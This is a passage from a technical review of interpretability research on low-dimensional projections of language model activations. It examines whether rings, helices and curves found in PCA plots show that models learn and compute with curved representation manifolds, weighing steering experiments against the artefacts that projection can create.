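# Low-dimensional projections of neural network activations and claims about learned manifolds

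## Activations, principal components and four meanings of "the model has learned a manifold"

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, often record these lists for many inputs, reduce each list to two or three numbers, and plot the results. In some plots, the days of the week form a ring, or the years of the twentieth century lie in order along a curve. Many papers conclude that the model has learned a manifold, which is roughly a smooth shape whose points represent the values of a concept.

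Some people take such a plot as evidence that the model uses the curved shape in its computation. Others reply that the reduction to two dimensions can produce the shape by itself, or that the shape comes from regularities in the training text without the model using it.

### From a sentence to a dot

When Mistral 7B, an openly available language model with about seven billion parameters, processes the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. These vectors then pass through 32 layers. Mistral 7B is a transformer, like most language models, and each layer computes an update z from the vector x it receives and passes on the sum x + z. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) writes out this step for a small example. The running vector at each token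 position is the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is an activation, such as the 4,096 numbers at "Monday" after layer 8. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

The researcher has already chosen a layer and a token. The choice of token matters because models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" depends on "On" and "Monday" but not on the missed train that comes later. Researchers differ in which token they use. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, plotted activations at the day's own token, while Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, collected theirs at the token just before the concept word.

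A single activation also carries a good deal that has nothing to do with the day. Researchers therefore write a prompt template, "On ___, she missed her train", fill the slot with each of the seven days, repeat this with other templates, and average. The class mean for Monday, also called its centroid, is the sum of all activations with the label "Monday" divided by their number:

μ(Monday) = (1/n) · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

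Averaging over sentences cancels much of what varies between them but keeps what they all have in common. It also hides how widely the activations for individual occurrences of "Monday" scatter.

### Principal component analysis

The usual way from 4,096 numbers to two is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard derivation. Start with n points, each a list of d numbers; they may be seven class means or thousands of single activations. Subtract their overall mean m from every point, so that the cloud sits around the origin. Then form the covariance matrix

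S = 1/(n − 1) · Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

This is a d-by-d table whose entry in row j and column k records how far coordinates j and k rise and fall together. For any direction a of length one, the variance of the points along a is aᵀSa. The direction that makes this as large as possible satisfies

S a = λ a

so it is an eigenvector of S, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the variance along it is the stretching factor λ, the eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, v₁. The second, v₂, has the largest variance among directions at right angles to v₁, and so on down. The last step is the projection: the dot for xᵢ goes at

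( v₁ · (xᵢ − m), v₂ · (xᵢ − m) )

The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the same data can come out mirrored in another program.

No other flat plane loses less, in the sense that the squared distances from the points to the plane add up to the smallest possible total. How much the plane keeps is the explained variance. For the first q components it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_q) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the denominator is the total spread of the points. Jolliffe and Cadima's own example has nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, and two components keep 95.5% of the spread. Text is often far less obliging. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, ran PCA on 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia that a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, and the first two components kept 6.6%.

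When principal components are computed from class means, the percentage of variance they keep can be misleading. Seven centred means span at most six dimensions, however wide the model is, so the first two components always keep at least a third of the variance. The percentage also leaves out the variation of individual activations around their class means, which may be much larger than the variation among the means.

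A high percentage of explained variance also doesn't guarantee that a PCA plot shows the data's true shape. Marchetti's example in *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) is weaker than this general point, but it illustrates the problem. He reexamined the fossil teeth and argued that they form a ring, where the PCA plot suggests a cluster.

The ring stands out clearly only under cosine distance, which ignores how far a point lies from the centre and keeps only its direction. Without that information, any cloud that surrounds its centre in a nearly flat plane will look like a ring. With ordinary distance, the evidence was much weaker. A t-SNE plot (described below) did not show the ring, and a separate test for loops found several of moderate strength instead of the one dominant loop found with cosine distance. Even without the teeth example, a small remainder can still contain a systematic pattern,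 because explained variance is a total.

### What a projection keeps and what it loses

A linear projection such as PCA maps straight lines to straight lines, or to a single point when the line runs end-on to the plane. It cannot bend anything. If seven dots lie on a ring in the plot, the seven points do not lie on a line in the full space. Distances obey Pythagoras:

(distance in the full space)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the discarded dimensions)²

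Projecting activations onto principal components never lengthens the distance between them, so a visible gap between two groups of dots is a real gap between the activations, but dots that overlap may represent activations that are far apart. In a set of 3,450 human genotypes, de Bodt and colleagues found groups that overlapped on the first two components but separated on the third.

Projection can also hide the structure of loops. Engels and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Yedidia that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, marks word positions with vectors that lie on a helix. A helix viewed along its axis looks like a circle because its turns overlap, so a closed ring in a plot can be an open curve in the full space. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) added the third component to published plots of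 weekday and month circles and saw structure that the two-dimensional plots had hidden. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns more generally against treating everything beyond a clean first few components as noise, since the remaining components may give the points their correct distances.

A real gap is a fact only about the data at hand. Its cause may be the concept, a quirk of the template, or one word being much more common than another, and the plot doesn't show which. PCA can also produce arches and waves from data that contain no such shape. The rule about distances holds only if both axes have the same scale, which de Bodt and colleagues recommend but most plotting software does not do by default. Stretching the second axis enough can make a thin ellipse look like a circle.

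Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, work out which points are neighbours in the full space and then move dots around the page until neighbours sit close together and other points sit apart, instead of projecting the data. This can tear a continuous shape, stretch it, or bunch it into clusters, and the distance between two clusters on the page means little. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any well-clustered t-SNE plot, data with almost no clusters can produce exactly the same plot. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged but can make all the distances nearly equal. The paper also shows that changing the squared distances among 200 equally distant points by at most about 1% produces strikingly different pictures. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data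 Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for the great majority of possible neighbour relations among n points, a faithful picture needs a number of dimensions that grows with log n, so two or three are not enough. That theorem matters less to the present dispute because rings and chains are among the exceptions that fit in a few dimensions.

### Flat sets and curved sets

A manifold is a set that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. For example, any short piece of a circle is nearly a line segment, so the circle has dimension one, and a single number, the angle, specifies a point on it. But a circle lies in a plane and doesn't fit in a line, so the number of principal components needed to contain a shape can exceed the shape's dimension. Marchetti notes that PCA will typically count at least m + 1 dimensions for a curved manifold of dimension m.

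A plane is a manifold too, of dimension two, and some of the confusion in this literature comes from that. Appapogu and colleagues write a flat set as all points of the form

L q + b

where the columns of L are k perpendicular directions, b is a fixed offset, and q is any list of k numbers. They keep the term "non-linear manifold" for sets that nobody can write this way. Applied to weekdays, the flat claim is that some plane holds the information about the day. The curved claim adds that the activations keep to a ring within the plane and leave its middle empty. Papers call a curved set of this kind, one per concept, a representation manifold, feature manifold or concept manifold. Some also speak of the "activation manifold" and mean the cloud of all activations together, whose low dimension many authors have noted, according to *How to track your tangent space* (2026). A result about the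 whole cloud does not establish a ring of weekdays inside it.

The word "linear" also has more than one meaning. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear because that subspace is not a line. Olah prefers to call a representation linear when its features combine by addition and a stronger feature is the same vector scaled up. By that definition, a linear representation can include a circle.

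Two common tools look for straight directions and can miss the difference. A probe is a simple model that predicts a label from activations, most often a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. A good linear probe does not rule out a curve, because one can read height off an arc just as well as off a straight pole. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports such a case, in which the mean of a model's output distribution was locally readable although the underlying representation was substantially curved. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Engels and colleagues describe, training minimises

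‖x − D · ReLU(E x)‖² + λ · (number of active directions)

where E computes a strength for each direction, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, the columns of D are the directions, and λ here sets the price of using one more of them. A curved set tends to show up in the dictionary as many similar directions, if the argument of Engels and colleagues is right. Researchers also use SAEs as a filter. They keep only the directions that respond to, say, years, rebuild the activations from those, and plot the rebuilt points. Such a plot shows a selected part of the activation.

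### Four claims

"The model has learned a manifold" can mean at least four things, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

The weakest of the four meanings is that the shape appears in one projection of one set of activations. Modell and colleagues give a good example for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. After an SAE filter and PCA to three dimensions, the years lie along a curve that weaves through the space.

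A claim about an arrangement means that distances in the full space have the shape, and that they keep it when the prompts change. Modell and colleagues measured distances for years by joining each year's point to its ten nearest neighbours and adding up the steps along the resulting network, which estimates the geodesic distance, or distance along the curve. Geodesic distance from 1900 put the years in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but equal steps in time did not give equal steps along the curve, because recent years lay further apart. When they replaced the year by log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between the transformed distances and the geodesic distances rose to 0.99. They chose that formula after the untransformed year had failed, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test on the next model than as a finding about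 this one. They also report that text embeddings, the vectors a model produces for whole texts, tended to match a simple set of distances only after a projection to a few dimensions. The discarded components often had clear structure too, so this result falls short of showing an arrangement in the full space.

The result can depend on how distance is measured. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares class means for the nodes of a hidden grid. Geodesic distances along a fitted surface reproduced a clean grid, while straight-line distances gave a warped one. The clean grid therefore depends on the researchers' fit as well as on the activations.

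A still stronger claim is that the model has learned a continuum, meaning that the places between the observed points are also occupied and meaningful. Drawing a curve through the points does not show this. Appapogu and colleagues compute the class means, project them with PCA, and run a smooth curve called a cubic spline through them in order. The spline fills every gap regardless of what the model does there. Olah suggests a better test, which is whether "midnight on Tuesday" has an activation between those of Tuesday and Wednesday.

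Use is the strongest of the four, the claim that the model computes with the shape. Evidence for it has to come from interventions. In steering, a researcher changes an activation during a forward pass, that is, while the model is computing its output, and observes what the model then does. Appapogu and colleagues replace the current activation h by

(1 − α) h + α s

where s is a point from the proposed shape and α sets the strength. If the output moves to the matching concept, that part of the space has an effect. It does not follow that the curve matters, since in their comparison of ten methods flat subspaces steered about as well as fitted curves. An arrangement can also exist where the obvious use is missing. GPT-2 has weekday and month circles, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 about months, which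 is about what guessing would give. GPT-2 may still use the circles for something else.

The word "learned" adds a condition to all four claims: the structure should be absent from the raw input and from an untrained copy of the network, which has the same design but random weights. Photographs of an object on a turntable already form a loop as lists of pixel values, and a random network will often preserve that loop. Single words are a cleaner case, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" enter the model as arbitrary entries in a list, with no order between them. Modell and colleagues, however, plotted the dates of the year from longer inputs such as "1st January" and "2nd January". All the January inputs share a word, so even an untrained network could be expected to group them by month, but not to put February next to January. The order of the months is therefore more likely to come from training,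 while the grouping within each month is not evidence of learning until someone has run the untrained copy.

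## The case that models work with curved representations

Text describes many things that vary by degree or in cycles, such as temperatures, ages, dates, colours and days of the week. A network that predicts text well has to represent them in a limited number of dimensions. Proponents of curved representations argue from this that a network places the values of such a concept along a curve or surface in a few dimensions, with related values close together, and that its later layers compute by rotating, shifting and comparing positions on that shape. If so, a ring in a plot of the network's activations shows a variable that the network uses, and changing that variable reliably requires knowing its shape.

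The boldest statement of the view is *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire regards geometric structures as the "data structures" of neural networks, and compares studying a model's computations without them to trying to work out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. It considers the evidence "abundant and undeniable", citing examples from circles for weekdays and months to a tree of life in a genomic model. Goodfire grants that straight directions work surprisingly often, but claims that where a concept lies on a curve, a straight-line edit pushes the activation into regions that the network can't handle.

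The company has a stake in the answer because it wants to use this geometry to extract scientific findings from models and control their behavior. Its researchers also wrote two of the main supporting papers with university colleagues.

### Features that do not come apart into lines

The older view is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, each concept has one direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of a few such directions. Engels and colleagues set out to refute the claim that each concept has only one direction. To do that, they needed a way to tell a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together.

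They define a feature as a function that assigns a point f in a few dimensions to every input in which the concept occurs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent,

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

or the points fall into two groups that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. The first kind is separable, and their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The second is a mixture, such as breeds of dog with one direction per breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either. A ring qualifies. However one turns it, the horizontal coordinate of a point narrows the vertical one down to two values, so the two are never independent, and no straight line contains more than a small part of the ring.

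Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts that any rotation achieves, where mutual information measures how much one quantity tells about another:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around a line:

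M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε · √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here v and c set the direction and position of the line, and the band's width ε was 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

The candidates came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two dictionary directions could rebuild a ring in a plane, but both would have to be active almost all the time, and SAE training penalizes every active direction. The penalty is lower with many directions spread around the ring, each covering a short stretch. Neighbouring directions point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and computed the indices on the principal components.

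In GPT-2 this gave 1,000 groups. The weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. Engels and colleagues had already picked these groups out by eye, so the ranking mainly serves as later support for their choice. The months dropped to 105th when the indices were combined in a different way. Mistral 7B also had weekday and month circles. The circles usually appear on the second and third components. The first component tracks how strongly the concept is present, which makes the whole shape closer to a cone.

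Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these indices describe statistics and don't measure computation. The definition also doesn't require anything to lie between the points, so one can still object that the weekday ring is just seven discrete states.

### Why a curve would be useful

A network could represent a year or a count as a position z on a straight line, but one reason to use a curve instead is that its layers rely heavily on weighted sums. A weighted sum can turn a position on a straight line only into a multiple of z plus a constant. Modell and colleagues point out that if the model stores 1, z, z² and so on up to zᵖ in separate directions, a weighted sum can produce any polynomial in z up to degree p, apart from a rescaling that keeps the vector at length one. The values of z then lie on a curve in p + 2 dimensions. This argument explains why a curved representation would be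 useful, but it doesn't show that networks learn one.

A second reason for models to use curved representations is limited room in their activation space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens with no information about how many characters each contains. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word still fits. The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks, and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually broke in the right place.

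They then averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 class means. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the counts follow something like a helix, and in the next three, they follow a more complicated twist. A linear probe also recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That result by itself would have suggested that the counts lie along a straight line.

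A curve that bends through a few dimensions, here six, keeps neighbouring counts apart without long vectors. On a straight line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to tell them from each other despite noise. With 150 counts, either the gaps become too small or the vectors at the far end become enormous, which works badly in transformers because they repeatedly rescale their activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions to represent one number.

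The same trade-off explains why the curve ripples. Suppose each count should resemble its near neighbours and have nothing to do with the rest. The table of similarities between counts then has a bright band along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and reproducing it exactly takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in k dimensions keeps the k largest eigenvectors of the table. This widens the band and adds faint stripes beside it, so that counts some way apart have negative similarity and counts further apart have positive similarity again. Engineers call the effect ringing, and it also appears when one removes the high frequencies from a sharp pulse. For points on a circle the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the curve has the form

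(w₁ cos θ, w₁ sin θ, w₂ cos 2θ, w₂ sin 2θ, …)

with weights w that depend on the width of the band. Haiku's class means show these stripes. So did a simulation by Gurnee and colleagues in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their closest neighbours and repelled all others. On an ordinary sphere the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the plots of colours, dates and years by Modell and colleagues.

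This explains the ripples well, but it weakens them as evidence that the model uses the curve. Any process that compresses a pattern of similarity between neighbours into a few dimensions will produce ripples, whether or not a later layer uses the result.

If a concept does lie on a curve, one would also like to know what distance along it means. Modell and colleagues have a theory of this. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. Each value z has a vector φ(z) of length one. Their first hypothesis is that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously, which makes the vectors for an interval an unbroken curve and the vectors for a cycle a loop. Their second is that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

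cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

where g falls as the distance grows. The rest takes two steps. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for a small d

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

Every short step in the concept therefore becomes a step on the curve that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. Adding up the steps gives their theorem:

length on the curve = √(−2g′(0)) · length in the concept

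The theorem is correct, but its second hypothesis, which requires the same g at every point, already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem is useful because it gives a testable prediction that geodesic distances should be proportional to distances in the concept.

For calendar years in GPT-2, the prediction failed until the paper switched to a logarithmic scale. The other two tests used OpenAI text embeddings of 3,072 numbers each. For dates of the year, the number of days apart around the cycle had a correlation of 0.97 with geodesic distance. Cosine similarity did not match the prediction for dates far apart, which the theory permits because its second hypothesis concerns only close values. The colour test took names from a public survey, excluded pale and very bright colours, names such as those of fruits and gemstones, and some outliers, and used the angle between hues as the distance.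 The colours came out in the order of the colour wheel, but the fit was loose enough that the paper calls it only weakly plausible. The paper's estimates also depend on a network of nearest neighbours, in which one false link across a gap can make distant points look close, and it reports that such networks often need pruning by hand.

### What a network can do with a curve

This evidence doesn't show that a model computes with the shape. To test that, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the weekday and month questions that GPT-2 had failed. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama answered 29. On the 144 month questions, Mistral scored 125 and Llama scored 143. Both models had only trivial accuracy on the same sums in plain notation, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

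Both also have a ring at the token for the starting day or month, and the experiment consisted of overwriting it. Engels and colleagues recorded the activations at that token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from those components to a circle, with day number α at the point

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

To change Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's two coordinates into the activation and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. Then they measured how far the output scores moved from the old answer to the new one. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months.

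In the early layers, writing those two numbers worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying the top five components, though that comparison isn't quite fair, because copying left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part could still encode the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

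They also tested the SAE plane, which they had found without using these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave a score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle (lower is better). When they used both at layer 6, the fitted circle stopped working (0.03), while the SAE plane reached −2.32. A plane that still works at another layer is more likely to be one the model relies on.

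So two dimensions are enough to set the day. It is less clear whether the ring matters beyond the plane it lies in, because the researchers supplied the circle as the target of the fit. In a further test on Mistral, they inserted points from across the plane, from the centre out to twice the ring's radius, and the top-scoring answer depended on the angle. That supports their reading that the angle encodes the day. It also suggests that the point doesn't have to lie exactly on the ring, although they recorded only the top answer and not whether the output as a whole still looked normal. The experiment also doesn't establish how the model adds. It might change the angle, or it might convert the month to a number and do ordinary base-10 arithmetic.

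The line-breaking study goes further, because Gurnee and colleagues found a component that needs more than one dimension to do its job. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. It decides how much the current token x draws on an earlier token y by computing a score

(W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices fixed in training. In Haiku, each line-break token carries the width of the line it ends, on a curve much like the one for the character count. Certain heads turn one curve against the other, so that count i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The score is then high when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

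A plain ring is enough to see why this needs a curve. Put the count at angle θ and the width at angle ω, and let the head rotate the count by a fixed angle δ. The score is

cos(θ + δ − ω)

which peaks when the two differ by exactly δ. If both numbers sat on straight lines through the origin, the score would be a constant times count times width. That product keeps growing with either number and has no peak at "five characters left".

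A linear map must be able to slide the curve along itself, which is possible for the curve of sines and cosines above but not for a generic, highly curved path. Haiku's curve is close to the sine-and-cosine kind, since sines and cosines capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

One such head gives nearly the same output for 5 and for 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their sum spreads the possible values evenly along a curve in two dimensions. The network computes the original count in a similar way. Each of five heads in the first layer estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, assuming an average of about four characters per token. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The final decision involves little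 curvature. The characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The interventions fit this account. Deleting the subspace for the character count hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In a sentence that had reached 42 characters, the researchers subtracted the class mean for 42 and added the mean for another count, changing only the six dimensions. This changed whether Haiku broke the line.

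They also created a kind of optical illusion for the model by inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose. Some of the counting heads attend to this string, which marks a point in records of code changes where counting restarts. The insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 79% without it. They tried 180 pairs of characters in all. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code delimiters.

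Swapping class means would work just as well if the counts were 150 unrelated points in six dimensions, so the evidence for the curve comes mostly from the heads' weights. Gurnee and colleagues also treat the curve as only one possible description of the representation. Ten dictionary features, each active over a range of counts, describe it about as accurately, and the researchers found the curve only after starting from those features. They prefer the curve because it makes the explanation shorter.

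### Following the curve or cutting across it

Goodfire's own experiments compare a path along the curve with a straight one. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They projected the layer 28 activation at the last token onto 64 principal components, averaged the results over all questions with the same answer, and drew a cubic spline through the averages. To fit a second curve to the model's behaviour, they averaged its probabilities for every possible answer over questions with the same correct answer, then took square roots so that ordinary distances would be meaningful.

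Distances along the two curves agree closely. The straight-line distances between activations agree less well with distances along the behaviour curve:

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. For letters and ages, both curves pass through the same labelled points in the same known order, so distance along either curve grows with the number of points in between. That alone would make two quite different curves correlate strongly. A fairer baseline would compare straight lines in one space with straight lines in the other.

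The steering results are stronger evidence. To steer the model from Tuesday to Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn, along either the spline or the straight line between the two class means. Along the spline, the most probable answer moved through Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words that weren't days became more probable than any day. The outputs' total deviation from the behaviour curve was 0.34 along the spline and 0.93 along the straight line for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. On average, the deviation was 2.8 times as large along the straight line.

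Besides following a different route, steering along the spline replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This should hardly matter for weekdays and letters, because their 49 and 48 prompts span fewer than 64 dimensions, so the components capture all the variation between prompts. For months, with 84 prompts, and ages, with 909, part of the spline's advantage may come from keeping the rest of the activation.

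A more basic difficulty is that a chain of straight segments from each day to the next would, like the spline, pass exactly through the class means for Wednesday and Thursday, where the model normally gives those answers. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered the same model along such chains at layer 19 and also report smooth changes in the output. So the evidence favours steering through the values in order, but it doesn't yet show that the bend between neighbouring values matters.

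The reverse test avoids part of this problem because it starts from behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the behaviour curve and used an optimiser to find a path of activations that would produce those outputs. The optimiser started from the straight line, which did not bias the search towards a curve. The paths it found lay closer to the activation curve than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, 0.75 against 0.32 for months and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. For ages the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so much of the path remained unexplained. The target outputs still included Wednesday and Thursday, so any successful path had to pass through regions that produce them. But the optimiser could have found such regions anywhere in the 32 dimensions it searched, and it tended to find them near naturally occurring activations.

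Wurgaft and colleagues also tested steering on a hidden grid of 25 places named with arbitrary nouns. The model sees only a long random walk between places and has to infer the layout. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but barely changed the column. They cite this as evidence against the idea that geometry merely reflects the training text. Word statistics may well explain why months form a circle, but they can't have provided a layout that the researchers invented.

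Their last example is a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The car's position lies on a curve that folds back on itself. Moving the activation along this curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted images, while moving it in a straight line produced blurred cars and sudden jumps. These images are better evidence than the accompanying correlations, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. The "behaviour" in those correlations is a set of probabilities that the researchers computed from the distances between an activation and the class means, so activations and behaviour agree partly by construction.

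### How common the shapes are

Bhalla and colleagues catalogued nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, because a handful of calendar concepts wouldn't justify calling geometry the data structure of neural networks. For each concept, they collected inputs that differ mainly in its value, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19, and ran PCA. For five of the concepts, they also list a steering check, in which they sorted the inputs into bins by value, moved a prompt's activation from one bin's mean to the next, and tracked the probabilities of a few indicative words.

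| Concept | Inputs | Number | Shape | Words followed while steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "The hex code … is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid | red to purple |
| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line | freezing to burning |
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | line | young to elderly |
| Weekday | a time of day and a day | 420 | circle | Monday to Sunday |
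| Year | "The date is …" | 199 | helix | 17 to 21 |
| Country | geographical coordinates | about 4,000 | tree | none |
| Formality | texts from an earlier study | 1,000 | line | none |
| Sentence length | text from Wikipedia | 5,000 | line | none |
| Political leaning | statements varied by GPT-5 | varies | one-dimensional | none |

The catalogue shows that a concept with graded values often produces an orderly picture, but it is weaker evidence for curvature. Four of the nine shapes are lines, and even if these bend a little, an ordered line is close to what the linear hypothesis predicts. Bhalla and colleagues write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that whether real activations meet the mathematical definition is an open problem.

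It is also unclear why the standard tools find so few of these shapes. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of features and recognised only a few rings, and they couldn't say whether their method was too weak or there was little to find. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the problem to the sparse autoencoder. In principle, it can represent a curve compactly, with a few directions that span the curve's subspace and are all active at every point. It can also shatter the curve, so that each direction covers a small stretch, or end up in between, with many overlapping and partly redundant directions, which they call dilution.

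They produced all three in synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, by changing how many directions the SAE could use at once. On Llama's activations, SAEs of five designs all tended towards dilution. Rebuilding a shape took many more directions than the shape has dimensions, and individual directions covered odd parts of it. For instance, some of the features for years respond to the last digit, so they become active every ten years.

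Goodfire gives the example of a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The automatic labels for the SAE features that make up this curve include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and names for the parties in a lawsuit. A reader would be unlikely to guess from these labels that the features belong together.

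If this is right, grouping features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, will miss many shapes, because features at opposite ends of a curve may point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together instead. They write sᵢ = 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit a model from statistical physics, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

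The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features after controlling for all the others. A strongly positive J suggests that two features reconstruct the same part of a shape together, and a strongly negative J suggests that they are active on different parts of it, so both are treated as signs of a common shape. In a small test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, this measure separated the three groups well, but cosine similarity did not. Counting how often one feature is active when another is active also worked well.

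Some dictionaries behave better than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve into nearly the same pieces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls grouping SAE features after the fact inefficient, and says the company is working on new architectures that look for manifolds directly.

The dilution argument makes the view harder to refute. If SAEs routinely break manifolds into pieces, a search that finds no ring in a dictionary is poor evidence that the model has none, so each proposed shape needs its own positive test. The search by Bhalla and colleagues recovered temperature and colours, which they had already checked by steering, and found a new shape that seems to track measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They list no steering check for the new shape and present it as a hypothesis.

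## The case that the projection can draw the shape by itself

Nearly all the shapes cited by proponents of curved representations first appeared in PCA plots. Statisticians learned to distrust some of these shapes decades before anyone plotted a language model's activations, because archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists kept finding the same arch in unrelated data. The objection is that PCA produces arches, rings and waves from almost any data in which neighbouring items are similar. If so, an arch in a plot of activations for different years shows little more than that nearby years have similar activations.

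### From distances to waves

PCA looks for directions in which the points vary most, but one can get the same plot from a table of how similar the points are. Let K be the n-by-n table

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − m) · (xⱼ − m)

where m is again the overall mean. Apart from a factor of n − 1, K has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix S. If uₖ is its k-th eigenvector, scaled to length one, and κₖ is the eigenvalue, then the dot for point i has the coordinate √κₖ · uₖ(i) on component k. The table K therefore determines the whole plot. The distances between the points in turn determine K, by a formula that Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, derive: square the distances, subtract the mean of each row and column, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½.

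Now take n points in a closed sequence, such as the days of the week, and suppose that similarity depends only on the number of steps r between two points, so that Kᵢⱼ = c(r). Multiplying K by a cosine wave gives, at point i,

Σ c(r) cos(2πk(i + r)/n) = [ Σ c(r) cos(2πkr/n) ] · cos(2πki/n)

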